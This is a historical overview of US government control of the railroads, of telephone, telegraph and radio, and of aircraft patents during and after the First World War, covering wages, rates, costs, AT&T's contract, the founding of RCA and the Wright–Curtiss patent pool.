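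Standardizing equipment took longer. American railroads reportedly used 2,023 styles of freight car, so a car that broke down on another railroad might have to wait for a part from its owner. The administration agreed on about 12 standard cars and six types of locomotive, each in two weights, with interchangeable parts. It ordered 100,000 cars and 1,430 locomotives. McAdoo did not expect the first new cars until September 1918, and the army was taking much of the factories' output for its railroads in France. The standard cars therefore did not contribute to the recovery that spring and summer.

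### Wages and rates in 1918

McAdoo needed to keep railroad workers, who could earn more in war plants. In January 1918 he appointed a Railroad Wage Commission under Franklin Lane, the secretary of the interior. It recommended raises on a sliding scale, from 43 percent for the lowest-paid workers down to nothing for those who earned $250 a month. The commission calculated these from wages at the end of 1915, so any raise a worker had received since then counted toward the recommended increase.

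McAdoo generally accepted the scale in an order of May 25 and made the raises retroactive to January 1. He went further than the commission by giving common laborers a raise of at least 2½ cents an hour and by recognizing the basic eight-hour day, although the commission had advised against changing working hours during the war. A later order gave about 500,000 shop workers, such as machinists and boilermakers, an average raise of about 13 cents an hour, and time and a half after eight hours.

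He also ordered equal pay for women who did the same work as men, and for Black employees who did the same work as white ones. By his own account, equal pay for Black workers had not been the general practice. The administration set up two adjustment boards to settle disputes, one for train crews and one for shop workers, with members from management and labor on each.

To pay for federal control, the Federal Control Act let the president introduce new rates by filing them with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could not suspend them while it investigated. The commission could still hear complaints and rule on whether a rate was reasonable, but it had to take into account the president's finding that the railroads needed the revenue. The companies had wanted higher rates for years, and within three months of taking over, the government had given itself the power to impose them.

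McAdoo raised freight rates by an average of 25 percent and set a minimum passenger fare of 3 cents a mile. Commuters paid 10 percent more, and passengers in sleeping and parlor cars paid extra. Britain, by contrast, had frozen its freight rates.

McAdoo expected the rate increases to roughly cover the higher cost of wages, fuel and supplies, though he admitted the estimate was partly guesswork. The wage increases applied from January 1, but he could not use the new power over rates until the act passed in late March, so shippers paid the higher charges for only part of the year. The government ran the railroads at a loss.

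### Effects on congestion and traffic

Conditions were at their worst just after the takeover. The winter was unusually severe, and 213 ocean-going steamers lay idle in New York harbor on January 6, 1918, waiting for cargo or coal. The British food controller, Lord Rhondda, warned Washington that he could not guarantee the Allies would hold out unless America sent more supplies. The railroads loaded 79,131 fewer cars of coal that month than in January 1917.

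Traffic recovered in the following months. McAdoo reported in September that none of the roughly 180,000 excess loaded cars remained on the eastern lines. The backlog of export freight at six North Atlantic ports fell from 44,320 carloads in December 1917 to 18,796 on October 1, 1918. The railroads loaded more coal than a year earlier in every month from February to July, for a total gain of about 438,000 carloads, several times the loss in January.

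The administration's publicity made some of the gains look larger than they were. The port survey reported that exports in September 1918, not counting bulk grain and coal, were 122 percent higher than in December 1917, one of the worst months of the crisis. Compared with September 1917, the increase was still an impressive 69 percent. That figure is a little too high because the survey left US government freight, which was light in 1917, out of that year's total.

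The national gains were smaller. In April 1918 the larger railroads produced 8.9 percent more ton-miles (tons carried multiplied by distance) than in April 1917, but they also had 5.1 percent more freight cars in service, so ton-miles per car rose by only about 3.6 percent. The average load per car rose by 14.4 percent, which suggests that cars were fuller but did not travel farther. A single month is weak evidence, and McAdoo himself thought it was too early to measure the effect of each reform.

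Other things helped clear the lines. Spring weather would have eased the congestion under any management. In January the federal fuel administrator, Harry Garfield, had ordered factories east of the Mississippi to close for fifteen days, partly to relieve the railroads. The closures reduced freight but did not improve the railroads' ability to carry it.

The permit system and joint control of the terminals still deserve much of the credit, because the backlog at the ports kept shrinking through the summer while exports rose well above the previous year's level. By then the shortages were at the mines, which often received cars faster than they could load them, and at the steel mills, which could not keep up with demand.

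It is harder to say whether the government had to take over the railroads to achieve this. In *Railroads and Government* (1922), the Princeton economist Frank Dixon judged the first year of federal operation a necessity and on the whole a success, but he also thought it had proved that many of the new methods would work under private management. The War Board's pooling order had been in effect for only about a month when Wilson acted. The weather that month was terrible, and the companies had no protection from prosecution, which Congress could have provided. Even with that protection, they would have needed higher rates, money for equipment and a way to share revenue, and the government would have had to supply or approve all three.

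## Returning the railroads and judging the results, 1919–1920

The armistice of November 1918 removed the military reason for federal control, but the government kept the railroads for almost sixteen more months. In December Wilson told Congress that he had no solution, though he thought that returning the lines with the old conditions unchanged would harm both the country and the owners. The law did not force him to decide, because its 21-month deadline for returning the railroads depended on a peace treaty, and the United States never ratified the Treaty of Versailles.

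### Three proposals

McAdoo, who was about to leave office, asked Congress to extend federal control to January 1924. The war had justified about $600 million of improvements in 1918. According to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, he thought that in peacetime he would need the owners' cooperation, and that 21 months was too short to plan and carry out network-wide improvements. A longer period would also show how well a unified system worked in normal conditions, which Dixon considered the real reason for the request. Walker Hines, who succeeded McAdoo as director general, supported the extension.

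The public did not, because people were impatient to return to peacetime conditions and many had found wartime control arbitrary. Dixon also objected that the standard return paid an owner the same amount whether his line ran well or badly. He expected five more years of control to end in government ownership, because the companies would owe the government more than they could repay. McAdoo predicted that it would end in private ownership.

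The railroad unions wanted public ownership without government management. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the railroads with bonds and lease them to a national corporation that had no capital of its own. The president would name five of the corporation's fifteen directors to represent the public, and the operating officials and the other employees would choose five each. After expenses and interest, the government and the employees would split any surplus equally. If the government's half exceeded 5 percent of operating revenue, the Interstate Commerce Commission would have to cut rates enough to absorb it.

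Representative Sims of Tennessee introduced the Plumb Plan as a bill on August 2, 1919. A newspaper report, *Propose Federal Ownership of Railroads*, named the four railroad brotherhoods and the American Federation of Labor as its backers. The campaign's pamphlet, Plumb Plan League's *Labor's Plan for Government Ownership and Democracy* (1919), said only that the federation had approved government ownership in principle and told its leaders to cooperate with the railroad unions. Several farmers' organizations also endorsed the plan.

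The Harvard Crimson's *The Plumb Plan* (1919) objected that railroad workers would set their own pay and taxpayers would cover it. The objection had some force, because employees would keep every dollar paid in wages but only half of every dollar of surplus. William Jennings Bryan, the former Democratic presidential candidate, complained that the plan was not democratic enough. In testimony printed in The Commoner (1919), he asked why some 20,000 officials should have as many directors as 2,000,000 other employees.

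The companies wanted their lines back, but on better terms than those of 1917. The Association of Railway Executives, which represented nearly all railroad managements, asked for freedom to merge, a single federal regulator for all rates, and a rule that rates must cover expenses and a fair return on property. Insurance companies and savings institutions that held railroad bonds formed their own association. That association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supplied most of the rate section that Congress adopted.

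Apart from the Plumb Plan, nearly every detailed proposal called for private ownership under stronger regulation, and the Interstate Commerce Commission also advised against government ownership or operation. Congress had meanwhile proved an unreliable source of money for the railroads. Early in 1919 a Senate filibuster blocked $750 million for the Railroad Administration, which had to postpone paying bills and call in loans until the money arrived in July. Wilson announced in May that he would return the railroads at the end of the year. On December 24 he set the return for March 1, 1920, which hurried Congress into finishing the legislation.

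### The Transportation Act of 1920

The House passed the final bill by 250 votes to 150 on February 21, and the Senate passed it by 47 to 17 two days later. Wilson signed it on February 28. The *Transportation Act of 1920* ended federal control at 12:01 a.m. on March 1.

For the next six months the government guaranteed each railroad half of its annual standard return. A company that wanted the guarantee had to accept it by March 15 and give the government anything it earned above that amount. Thirty-nine of the larger railroads declined. Nobody could lower rates before September 1 without the commission's approval. Congress also set up a $300 million fund for loans of up to five years at 6 percent, and the railroads had borrowed $226 million from it by August 1921.

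The act required the commission to set rates so that the railroads in each region would together earn a "fair return" on the value of their property. Congress fixed that return at 5½ percent until March 1922, and the commission could add another half a percent for improvements. The Treasury would not make up the difference if a railroad earned less. The railroads earned only about 3.3 percent on the commission's valuation in 1921 and 4.1 percent in 1922. *On the Transportation Act of 1920* (Joy, 2021) notes that higher rates still made the act controversial.

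Competing railroads had to charge the same rates, so a rate that kept a weak line in business could make a strong one very profitable. Congress therefore required a railroad to give up part of any income above 6 percent of its property's value, a rule known as recapture. Suppose a line worth $100 million earned $8 million. Of the $2 million excess, it would put $1 million into its own reserve and pay $1 million to the commission, which could lend the money to other railroads. Once the reserve reached $5 million, or 5 percent of the line's value, the company could use its half of the excess for any lawful purpose.

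### What control cost the Treasury

The largest cost was the gap between what the railroads earned and what the government owed their owners. In April 1920 Hines put this gap at $678 million for the larger railroads. Losses on other lines and the express business, missing stocks of materials, interest and administration brought his total to $900 million. In May 1921 a later director general, James Davis, raised the estimate to more than $1.2 billion. He had to allow for late claims, including damages from a Minnesota forest fire and payments to short lines that referees had ruled were under federal control in early 1918.

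The six-month guarantee was an additional cost. The railroads that accepted it were due about $418 million, and they lost more than $250 million on operations, so Dixon put the guarantee's cost at $668 million. Davis later gave President Calvin Coolidge lower figures, which Time reported as $536 million for the guarantee and $1,123.5 million for the 26 months of control.

| Published total | Source | What it counts |
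|---|---|---|
| $900 million | Hines, 1920 | Losses during the 26 months of control, before late claims |
| Just over $1 billion | Financial History | Described as the total payment to the companies |
| $1.12 billion | Davis, in Time | Losses during the 26 months, in a later estimate |
| $1.66 billion | Davis's two figures added together | The same losses plus the six-month guarantee |
| $1.75 billion | Congress's grants to September 1920 | Money made available, including some that the government lent or invested |
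| $1.85 billion or more | Dixon | Davis's 1921 estimate plus the guarantee, without the companies' disputed maintenance claims |

The Financial History figure is too small to be the total rent and is much closer to the government's loss. If the railroads that accepted the guarantee were due $418 million for half a year, their rent alone for 26 months would have been about $1.8 billion.

The loss estimates exclude the money the companies still owed the government. Dixon expected these debts to reach about $940 million, much of it for wartime improvements. A Federal Reserve Board paper counted about $1.5 billion in loans and claims and warned that the government might never collect substantial parts of it unless the railroads' finances improved.

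The equipment loans caused the most bitter quarrel. The administration had spent $381 million on its standard freight cars and locomotives and assigned them to railroads. Some railroads said they did not need the equipment or could not use the types they got. The companies also wanted the government to bear the extra cost of buying at wartime prices. They eventually paid $71 million in cash and gave the government notes for the other $310 million.

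The railroads also claimed $768 million for maintenance they said the government had neglected. Nobody had surveyed the tracks or counted the supplies at the takeover, so neither side could prove how much the property's condition had changed. The government wanted to compare maintenance spending with spending in the three base years, adjusted for prices. The companies wanted to compare the physical results, because they thought a day's work had accomplished less during the war. In August 1921 the commission favored the government's method in a ruling on the guarantee period.

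By July 1921 Davis had settled $226 million of these claims for $68 million, or about 30 cents on the dollar. Dixon inferred that the companies had inflated their claims to gain room to bargain. But they badly needed cash, so the discount does not show how much of the damage was real.

Settling with the railroads' owners took years. The Treasury at first refused to make partial payments after the guarantee ended, which tied up about $600 million until Congress changed the law in February 1921. By the time President Warren Harding sent Congress one of Davis's reports, the government had settled with the owners of 80 percent of the mileage, according to *Uncle Sam as a Railroad Conductor*. The Director General of Railroads included a final report on the carriers' claims in his report for 1924, almost five years after control ended.

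Lawsuits lasted longer. The US National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists case files up to 1930 and a general counsel's office that closed in 1933. One dispute over payments to railroads that had run their own lines for part of the control period reached the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court ruled that the government could not recover money the commission had awarded, even if the commission had misread the statute. The Railroad Administration formally existed until 1939.

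### The dispute over the results

Hines claimed in his final report that unified operation had made federal control cost considerably less than private control would have. He also argued that the public had paid less in rates and taxes combined than it would have in rates high enough to preserve the companies' credit. He was defending his own record, but he was right that rates had lagged behind prices. Robert Woolley, a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission, calculated in 1919 that freight rates had risen by at most about 44 percent since mid-1917. The prices of goods such as food, cloth, steel and fuel had risen by 75 percent or more.

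War traffic explains less of the loss. Traffic was heavy in 1918, but Dixon put that year's deficit at only $200 million and blamed all of it on the delay between raising wages and raising rates. Most of the $678 million shortfall therefore came after the war. Earnings fell in a brief recession early in 1919, and the steel and coal strikes reduced them again that autumn. The administration was reluctant to raise rates a second time, though its costs kept growing.

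The six months after the return offer a rough test of federal management. By Davis's figures, the government's losses averaged $43 million a month while it ran the railroads and $89 million a month while their owners ran them under the guarantee. Fetter, in *Modern Economic Problems*, describes net earnings as close to zero by mid-1920. The commission then granted a large rate increase that took effect in September. These figures suggest that low rates and rising costs did more damage than federal managers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, since they had taken back a disrupted network and the guarantee gave them little reason to cut costs.

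Critics had a better case on labor costs. Dixon held the administration responsible for spreading the eight-hour day and overtime pay, and for national agreements setting common work rules across the railroads. He thought these policies and the reluctance to raise rates largely explained the deficits. Private managers would have faced many of the same wage demands, but they did find savings later. Running costs fell from 77.9 percent of revenue in 1923 to 74.1 percent in 1925, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*, although rates hardly changed. Wage cuts in 1921 and 1922 had made these savings easier.

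The complaint about worn equipment was partly true. Dixon found that impartial experts generally agreed the track was in worse condition in 1920 than at the takeover. Freight cars were also in worse condition, but locomotives were not. *USRA and Utah Railroads* reports that heavy traffic from the neighboring Southern Pacific had damaged the Western Pacific's light rails. But the owners also got back more equipment and other improvements. *Railway earnings in 1919* estimates new investment in 1918 and 1919 at about $1.2 billion.

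Later writers have continued the argument. Martorelli (2024), in *Financial History*, calls federal control "reasonably successful" but controversial. Sciabarra's libertarian essay, *Government and the Railroads During World War I*, borrows the historian Gabriel Kolko's idea of "political capitalism" and traces government control to railroad leaders' efforts since the 1870s to escape competition. Sciabarra's account fits the executives' request for a rule on adequate rates, but it fits less well with recapture, which took money from the most profitable companies, or with the 39 railroads that turned down the guarantee.

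Dixon's mixed verdict is the most convincing. He considered the first year of government control successful but 1919 an unsatisfactory year of waiting, in which the administration could make no long-term plans because everyone expected it to close. The delay in returning the railroads was therefore one of the drawbacks of government control.

### The Labor Board and other legacies

Some wartime methods survived in the new law. Railroads could now pool traffic or revenue with the commission's approval, a permission the Railroads' War Board had needed in 1917 and could not get. The commission gained emergency powers over freight cars, authority to set minimum rates, and control over new issues of railroad stocks and bonds. Congress also asked the commission to plan the merger of the railroads into a limited number of systems.

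The act created a nine-member Railroad Labor Board to rule on wages and working conditions for about two million workers. The board had no effective way to enforce its decisions. It raised wages in 1920 but approved deep cuts in 1921. In 1922 it approved another cut of 7 cents an hour for repair and maintenance workers, an average of 12 percent. Some companies had also begun sending repair work to nonunion contractors.

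On July 1, 1922, about 400,000 shopmen, the workers who repaired locomotives and cars, went on strike. The board declared that they had forfeited their rights under the act and encouraged railroads to hire permanent replacements, so the strikers no longer saw it as a neutral judge. The companies rejected a compromise that Harding proposed. His attorney general obtained an injunction against the strike on September 1, and many shopmen settled with individual railroads.

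Federal control contributed to the conflict by raising wages and setting national work rules that the companies wanted to undo. Falling prices and a weak economy would probably have led to wage cuts anyway. The larger railroads and the unions then negotiated the Railway Labor Act, which Coolidge signed on May 20, 1926. It replaced the Labor Board with a Board of Mediation to help the two sides reach their own agreements.

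## Federal control of telephones, telegraphs and radio, 1917–1919

The federal government took over radio nearly nine months before it took the railroads, and took the telephone and telegraph lines seven months after them. Congress wrote detailed terms for the railroads but left most decisions about communications to the Navy, which ran radio, and the Post Office, which ran the wires. Leaders of both departments had also wanted government control in peacetime, so many people doubted that the war was their real reason.

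### The Navy takes over radio

On April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany, President Wilson ordered the takeover of every radio station the Navy needed and allowed the closure of the rest. His order, which the State Department printed as *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), relied on a 1912 radio law. The Navy already had 55 stations and took over 59 commercial ones, according to an editors' note to a letter by Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels. *Engineering Bureau WWI*, a naval history, lists eight high-power stations among them, including a German-owned one at Sayville, Long Island. Amateurs had to take down their antennas and seal their equipment.

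The Navy had a clear military use for the stations. It improved the transatlantic ones partly as a backup in case German submarines cut the undersea cables, according to the magazine Radio Broadcast.

But the Navy had also wanted control of radio in peacetime. In December 1916 the chairman of the House committee responsible for radio introduced a bill to give the Navy the whole system, but the bill died in committee. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, a letter drafted in March 1917, Daniels argued that the power to take over stations when war broke out was not enough, and that government stations could also serve commerce in peacetime.

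### Patents, purchases and the founding of RCA

Rival patents had made it risky to build modern radio equipment, because using one owner's invention could bring a lawsuit from another. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo 2013), a history of the wartime takeovers, several owners held rights to the vacuum tube, which could detect and amplify radio signals. They included the American Marconi Company, AT&T and Edwin Armstrong, a Columbia University student. General Electric held the patent on the Alexanderson alternator, used in long-distance transmitters.

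Franklin Roosevelt, then a Navy Department official, promised that the government would cover its suppliers if patent owners sued them. Government lawyers thought a 1910 law already moved that liability from the supplier to the government, but the Supreme Court rejected their reading in 1918. Congress then changed the law so that patent owners could seek a remedy for a government contractor's infringement only from the United States. Owners could still claim payment but could no longer sue to stop the contractor's work. The Navy therefore got the equipment it wanted without seizing the companies that made it.

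The Navy also bought stations. In December 1918 the New York Herald reported that the Navy was acquiring all the shore stations of the Federal Telegraph Company and all but four of American Marconi's, which would increase its total from 58 to 111. Unlike wartime control, these purchases meant that the Navy would own the stations after the war.

Ten days after the armistice, the same committee chairman introduced a new bill to give the Navy permanent control of radio, with support from Wilson and Daniels. The Navy had few allies: it had offended both the large companies and the amateurs, and the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department each wanted to control radio themselves. Members of Congress were angry that the Navy had bought radio companies. The committee shelved the bill, Congress barred further purchases, and one member called for Daniels's impeachment. The Navy tried again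 in July 1919 without success.

The Navy still refused to let radio return to American Marconi, which it believed was under British control. The Navy approached Owen Young, General Electric's general counsel, about forming an American company, which became the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919. RCA's charter allowed only US citizens to be officers or directors and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the stock. American Marconi transferred all its assets to RCA in return for shares.

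RCA, General Electric and AT&T then licensed their patents to one another, much as aircraft makers had done during the war. Janson and Yoo describe the result as a government-approved monopoly. The Navy had failed to nationalize radio, but it had brought the industry under American control. American Marconi's shareholders received stock, though they had little choice of buyer once the Navy had ruled out a return to the old arrangement.

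### Why the government took the wires

Postmasters general had been asking for a government telegraph since the 1840s. Albert Burleson, who took the job under Wilson in 1913, wanted the telephone system as well. By then the United States was the only major country where private companies owned the telephones. In January 1914 Burleson sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages making the case for public ownership, but Wilson did not press for it.

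The war gave Burleson another chance. Telegraph operators called a strike for April 1918 to get Western Union, the largest telegraph company, to accept their union. They postponed it while the National War Labor Board tried to arbitrate, then called another for July 8 but dropped it at the request of the secretary of labor. Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, said he would rather have the government take over than accept the union.

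A resolution to authorize a takeover reached the House on June 27. The only witnesses at its committee hearing were Burleson, Daniels and Secretary of War Newton Baker, all known supporters of permanent government control. Burleson argued that the government needed to control the wires to stop spies from using them, and that a strike might paralyze much of the system. After supporters produced a letter from Wilson endorsing the resolution, the House passed it 222 to 4.

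The U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution To authorize the President, in time of war* (1918) let Wilson take any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system when he thought national security or defense required it. It entitled the owners to just compensation but set no formula for calculating it. Control would end when the United States ratified a peace treaty. A press report of the signing, *Approves Wire Control Bill*, described wages and the right to organize as pressing questions that gave Wilson grounds to act at once.

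Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if there was a telegraph strike. He signed the resolution on July 16 and ordered the takeover six days later, although the union had already called off its strike. The government took control at the end of July. It did not take the undersea cables until November. Burleson's order came a week after the armistice, so critics accused the administration of using the war as an excuse.

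The secrecy argument was weak. CIMSEC, a naval affairs website, notes that Wilson had already issued a censorship order for cables, telegraphs and telephones in 1917, while private companies still ran them. The U.S. Congress did not make it a crime to tap the lines during government operation until October 29, 1918, and it could have banned tapping without a takeover. Captain David Todd, a senior naval officer, pointed out that the wire companies were more cooperative than the radio companies and that their lines suffered less from interference. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems*, a post by the communications economist Douglas Galbi, concludes that no specific wartime need clearly justified the takeover.

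The risk of a strike was a better reason for federal control, since the union had called two strikes in three months, but a strike threatened the telegraph more directly than the telephone. Carlton told senators that he saw no need to take the telegraphs and even less reason to take the telephones.

### The contract with AT&T

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its local subsidiaries made up the Bell System, the country's largest telephone network. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, had campaigned against public ownership for years. When he went to see Burleson in July 1918, he told two colleagues that he had never felt so helpless. At the meeting he pledged the company's cooperation and let Burleson decide what to pay it. Burleson had expected a selfish tycoon, but he soon came to rely on Vail as a confidential adviser.

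AT&T nevertheless made the first offer on October 4, 1918, and Burleson accepted it the next day, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937). The government agreed to pay operating costs, taxes and interest, set aside 5.72 percent for depreciation, and keep the property in its existing state of repair. It guaranteed AT&T's usual dividend of $8 a share and protected the company from any injury claims or expenses that arose under federal control.

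The contract also preserved the fee of 4.5 percent of revenue that the local Bell companies paid to AT&T. A local company that took in $10 million would owe AT&T $450,000, whether or not it made a profit. If higher rates increased its revenue to $12 million, the fee would rise to $540,000.

Railroad owners paid interest and dividends out of their standard return, but AT&T's contract made the government directly responsible for those costs. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government guaranteed AT&T its previous rate of return and took on all the risk. AT&T got these terms partly because Congress had set no compensation formula, so Burleson had to negotiate with the company. He also needed its managers, because the Post Office had almost nobody who could run a telephone network.

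Wilson's takeover order, *A Proclamation* (1918), left the companies' owners, managers and boards operating the lines. Burleson first supervised them through a Wire Control Board made up of himself, two postal officials and David Lewis, a former congressman who had long campaigned for public ownership. On January 1, 1919, an operating board of industry executives took over the work. Two of its four original members came from AT&T, one came from Western Union, and one represented the independent telephone companies, those outside the Bell System.

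McAdoo had made his railroad managers give up their company positions, but Burleson's board consisted of current company officers. They could advise him to raise rates that their own companies would later collect. AT&T's Nathan Kingsbury told Congress in 1919 that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations.

### Consolidation and the fight with Clarence Mackay

Burleson used his authority to reduce competition, which he considered wasteful. In August 1918 he ordered telephone companies to go ahead with existing merger plans and to draw up new ones where the public wanted a single system. He eventually approved 34 mergers of competing telephone operations. He also said that, where practicable, he would require long-distance companies to connect with local systems that had no long-distance lines. From December 1, every telegraph office had to accept any type of message that any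 of the companies handled.

These policies suited Vail, who had long wanted one national telephone system, but not Clarence Mackay, who headed the Commercial Cable Company and the Postal Telegraph system, Western Union's main rivals. Mackay was also an old opponent of AT&T. The Federal Communications Commission's report describes his plan to gain control of AT&T in the years before 1910, when Vail acquired his shares.

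In December 1918 Burleson ordered Commercial Cable and Western Union to run their Atlantic cables under one management. He cited the "present emergency", although the fighting had ended a month earlier. Mackay refused because the order would have ended the competition that his company's separate existence depended on. Burleson wanted managers who were "in complete accord with the ends desired", so he took the cables away from Mackay's managers and put Western Union's president in charge.

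Mackay's companies continued to resist. On March 19, 1919, Burleson removed their officers and directors from any part in running the business and appointed A. F. Adams, the independents' representative on the operating board, to manage it. Burleson left owners in charge only while they cooperated, as Vail had, and Mackay lost control of his companies for as long as the government held the lines.

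### Higher charges and the strike of 1919

On August 28, 1918, four weeks after the takeover, Burleson introduced a connection charge that AT&T had wanted for years, although customers had expected government control to make calls cheaper. A new subscriber paid $5, $10 or $15, depending on the monthly rate. Burleson later admitted that these amounts were meant to save labor and materials by discouraging new orders and were unrelated to the cost of installation. After the armistice he reduced the charge to $3.50 and kept it as an ordinary business fee.

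Long-distance rates rose by 20 percent on January 21, 1919. The new schedule halved the price of calls between 8:30 p.m. and midnight, and cut it by three-quarters from midnight to 4:30 a.m., to spread traffic across the day. Burleson also raised telegraph rates by 20 percent, and in March he approved higher local telephone rates. Janson and Yoo put the value of the long-distance and local increases at about $50 million.

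State regulators had set local rates before the war, and courts in ten states blocked some of the new federal rates. AT&T lent its general solicitor to the Post Office to prepare the defense, and its general counsel directed the cases from the background. On June 2, 1919, in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 8–1 that Congress's war power extended to local rates while the government operated the lines. It also held that courts could not judge whether conditions had justified the takeover or what had motivated it.

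Workers were unhappy too. Before the takeover, Burleson had told Congress that wire employees who worked for the government should not belong to any outside organization. In September 1918 he appointed a committee on pay and working conditions that included Julia O'Connor, a leader of the telephone operators' union. He then announced that the Post Office would treat union and nonunion workers alike.

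That did not prevent a large telephone strike in New England in April 1919. Burleson said that a strike against the government was "not permissible" and that he could not raise wages simply because workers demanded it. He estimated in a telegram to Wilson that extending the Boston operators' demands to the whole country would cost the Bell companies nearly $40 million and the independents nearly $12 million. The government now had to hold down costs like any other employer, but it also claimed the right to forbid a strike.

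Telegraph operators began another strike on June 11. Joseph Hayes, who led an association of Western Union employees, told Congress that federal control had ended their extra pay for Sunday work. He said his members, unlike railroad workers, preferred private management.

The higher rates did not cover the government's costs. The government owed AT&T $13 million under the contract, and the company waived $4 million of that to speed up the settlement. The Treasury set aside about $4 million more for the other companies. Kingsbury blamed the loss on the delay between rising expenses and rising rates. He had a reason to favor that explanation, since he was asking Congress to protect the new rates, but it matches what happened on the railroads in 1918.

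### The return of the wires

Burleson hoped to keep the network. In December 1918 a House committee chairman proposed letting him negotiate to buy telephone lines, subject to approval by Congress. By late January the committee had decided that the government should return the wires at the end of 1919.

Support for federal control then collapsed. State regulators wanted their powers back, workers had gained little, and customers disliked the new charges. Even Representative James Aswell, who sponsored the resolution in the House, was ready to apologize for it if federal control meant higher rates. On May 19 Vail and the head of the independents' association asked Congress to return their property.

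Congress ended federal control without waiting for the peace treaty. Wilson signed the act on July 11, and the government returned the lines at midnight on July 31, exactly a year after taking them. AT&T had campaigned to keep Burleson's rates for a year after the return, but Congress kept them for four months at most.

### Whether AT&T came out stronger

In 1937, staff at the Federal Communications Commission thought AT&T had done very well out of federal control. They pointed out that the company had won nationwide rate increases it had previously had to seek state by state, while the government was left with a deficit of more than $9 million. They suggested that AT&T had arranged the return of the wires once the Supreme Court had approved the rates. But Vail had asked for the wires back two weeks before the ruling, so it cannot have been his only reason.

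The rate increases were also less of a windfall than they appear. According to Kingsbury, AT&T's yearly payroll rose from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper doubled between 1914 and 1917. Part of the payroll increase came from the network's growth, but the company would have needed higher rates under any management. Federal control let it get them faster and overrode state regulators who might have refused. AT&T also kept the connection charge, which Burleson had introduced as a war measure.

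Janson and Yoo attribute part of AT&T's later monopoly to Burleson's mergers, which sped up a consolidation that also had other causes. In the Kingsbury Commitment, a 1913 settlement with the Justice Department, AT&T had promised to stop buying direct competitors. Its purchases of telephone lines then fell for several years. They began to rise in 1917, when independents that no longer wanted to compete persuaded the department to allow exchanges of territory, and jumped in 1918. Purchases fell again after the government returned the wires to the companies, until Congress ended antitrust review of telephone mergers in 1921.

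Historians also disagree about why the government lost money. Janson and Yoo think the episode shows that governments struggle to control costs in an industry that needs constant investment and whose technology is changing. The commission's staff blamed the contract and the way Burleson organized control, because the same executives ran the telephones before, during and after the takeover. The staff's explanation accounts better for the deficit. A government that guarantees the owners' income and leaves their managers in charge has few ways to hold down costs in any industry.

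AT&T's clearest gain was political, because many voters now associated public ownership, which the company had argued against for years, with higher bills and strikes. Members of Congress kept proposing a government telephone system during the 1920s, but none of their plans won substantial support.

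## Aircraft makers under government direction, 1917–1919

During the First World War, the US government directed aircraft production without seizing the aircraft companies, whose owners kept their factories and managers. The government was by far the companies' most important customer, and it also chose designs, advanced money, bought machinery and pressed the leading patent holders to share their rights.

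The American aircraft industry was young and small. The Wright brothers had first flown in 1903, but by 1917 American aviation had fallen far behind Europe's. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015) quotes a review in which the historian Tom Crouch calls this "beyond doubt." Two firms, named after the Wrights and their rival Glenn Curtiss, dominated the business, according to Vander Meulen's encyclopedia entry *Aircraft Industrialists*. The army had bought little from them. Until mid-1916, Congress had never given the Signal Corps, which was responsible for army aviation, more than $2.5 million a year. That figure comes from an army finance officer's testimony, summarized in the Government Printing Office's *Abstract of Aircraft Investigation* (1919), an official guide to the wartime inquiries.

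Bradsher recounts in *Penguins Don't Fly* that the public learned on June 8, 1917, of a program to build 20,000 airplanes, which would supposedly decide the war months before an American army could fight in Europe. On July 24 Congress appropriated $640 million, 256 times the Signal Corps's old maximum. The program later needed another $884 million.

### The Wright and Curtiss patents

A pilot keeps an airplane level by increasing the lift on one wing and reducing it on the other. The Wrights did this by twisting the wings, but their 1906 patent claimed any system that moved the outer edges of the wings in opposite directions. Curtiss used ailerons, or wing flaps, and the Wrights sued him in 1909. An appeals court upheld their victory on January 13, 1914, according to the ABA Journal's *Wright Brothers Awarded Patent on Flying Machine*.

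Bittlingmayer (1988), in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, describes how Curtiss's lawyer, W. Benton Crisp, had him slightly change how he controlled the ailerons, so the Wright company had to start a new lawsuit. In 1916 Curtiss received his own patent on a flying boat with wing flaps, so an aircraft maker might now owe royalties to both companies.

Orville Wright had meanwhile sold his business, and its successor, Wright-Martin, pressed the claims harder. In December 1916 it demanded 5 percent of every manufacturer's gross revenue, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. For a firm that built ten airplanes a year, the minimum came to $1,000 per airplane, the same amount Bittlingmayer says Wright-Martin demanded and sometimes got.

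In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement. Congress then authorized the government to condemn the patents, which meant it could buy them whether or not the owners wanted to sell. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, proposed a patent pool in which the companies would license one another on fixed terms. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history of the Wrights' disputes, the proposed royalty was 1.25 percent instead of the 5 percent Wright-Martin wanted.

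The government could offer aircraft orders as well as threaten to condemn patents. Wright-Martin and Curtiss accepted the patent pool in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the pool, was formed on July 24, the day of the $640 million appropriation, according to the conference paper *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*.

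### The terms of the pool

Each of the eight founding companies paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every airplane it built. The table shows how the association divided that money under the original terms.

| Recipient | Share per aircraft | Due on 10,000 aircraft | When payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright-Martin | $135 | $1,350,000 | At $2 million, or when the 1906 patent expired |
| Curtiss | $40, then $175 once Wright-Martin's payments ended | $400,000 | At $2 million, or when the 1916 patent expired |
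| The association | $25 | $250,000 | No cap |
| Total | $200 | $2,000,000 | |

Wright-Martin alone would have collected $10 million on 10,000 aircraft at the $1,000 an airplane it had been asking. Under the pool, it would reach its $2 million cap after 14,815 airplanes. If manufacturers had built all 20,000 planned airplanes before either patent expired, they would have paid $2 million to Wright-Martin, about $1.5 million to Curtiss and $500,000 to the association, for a total of $4 million.

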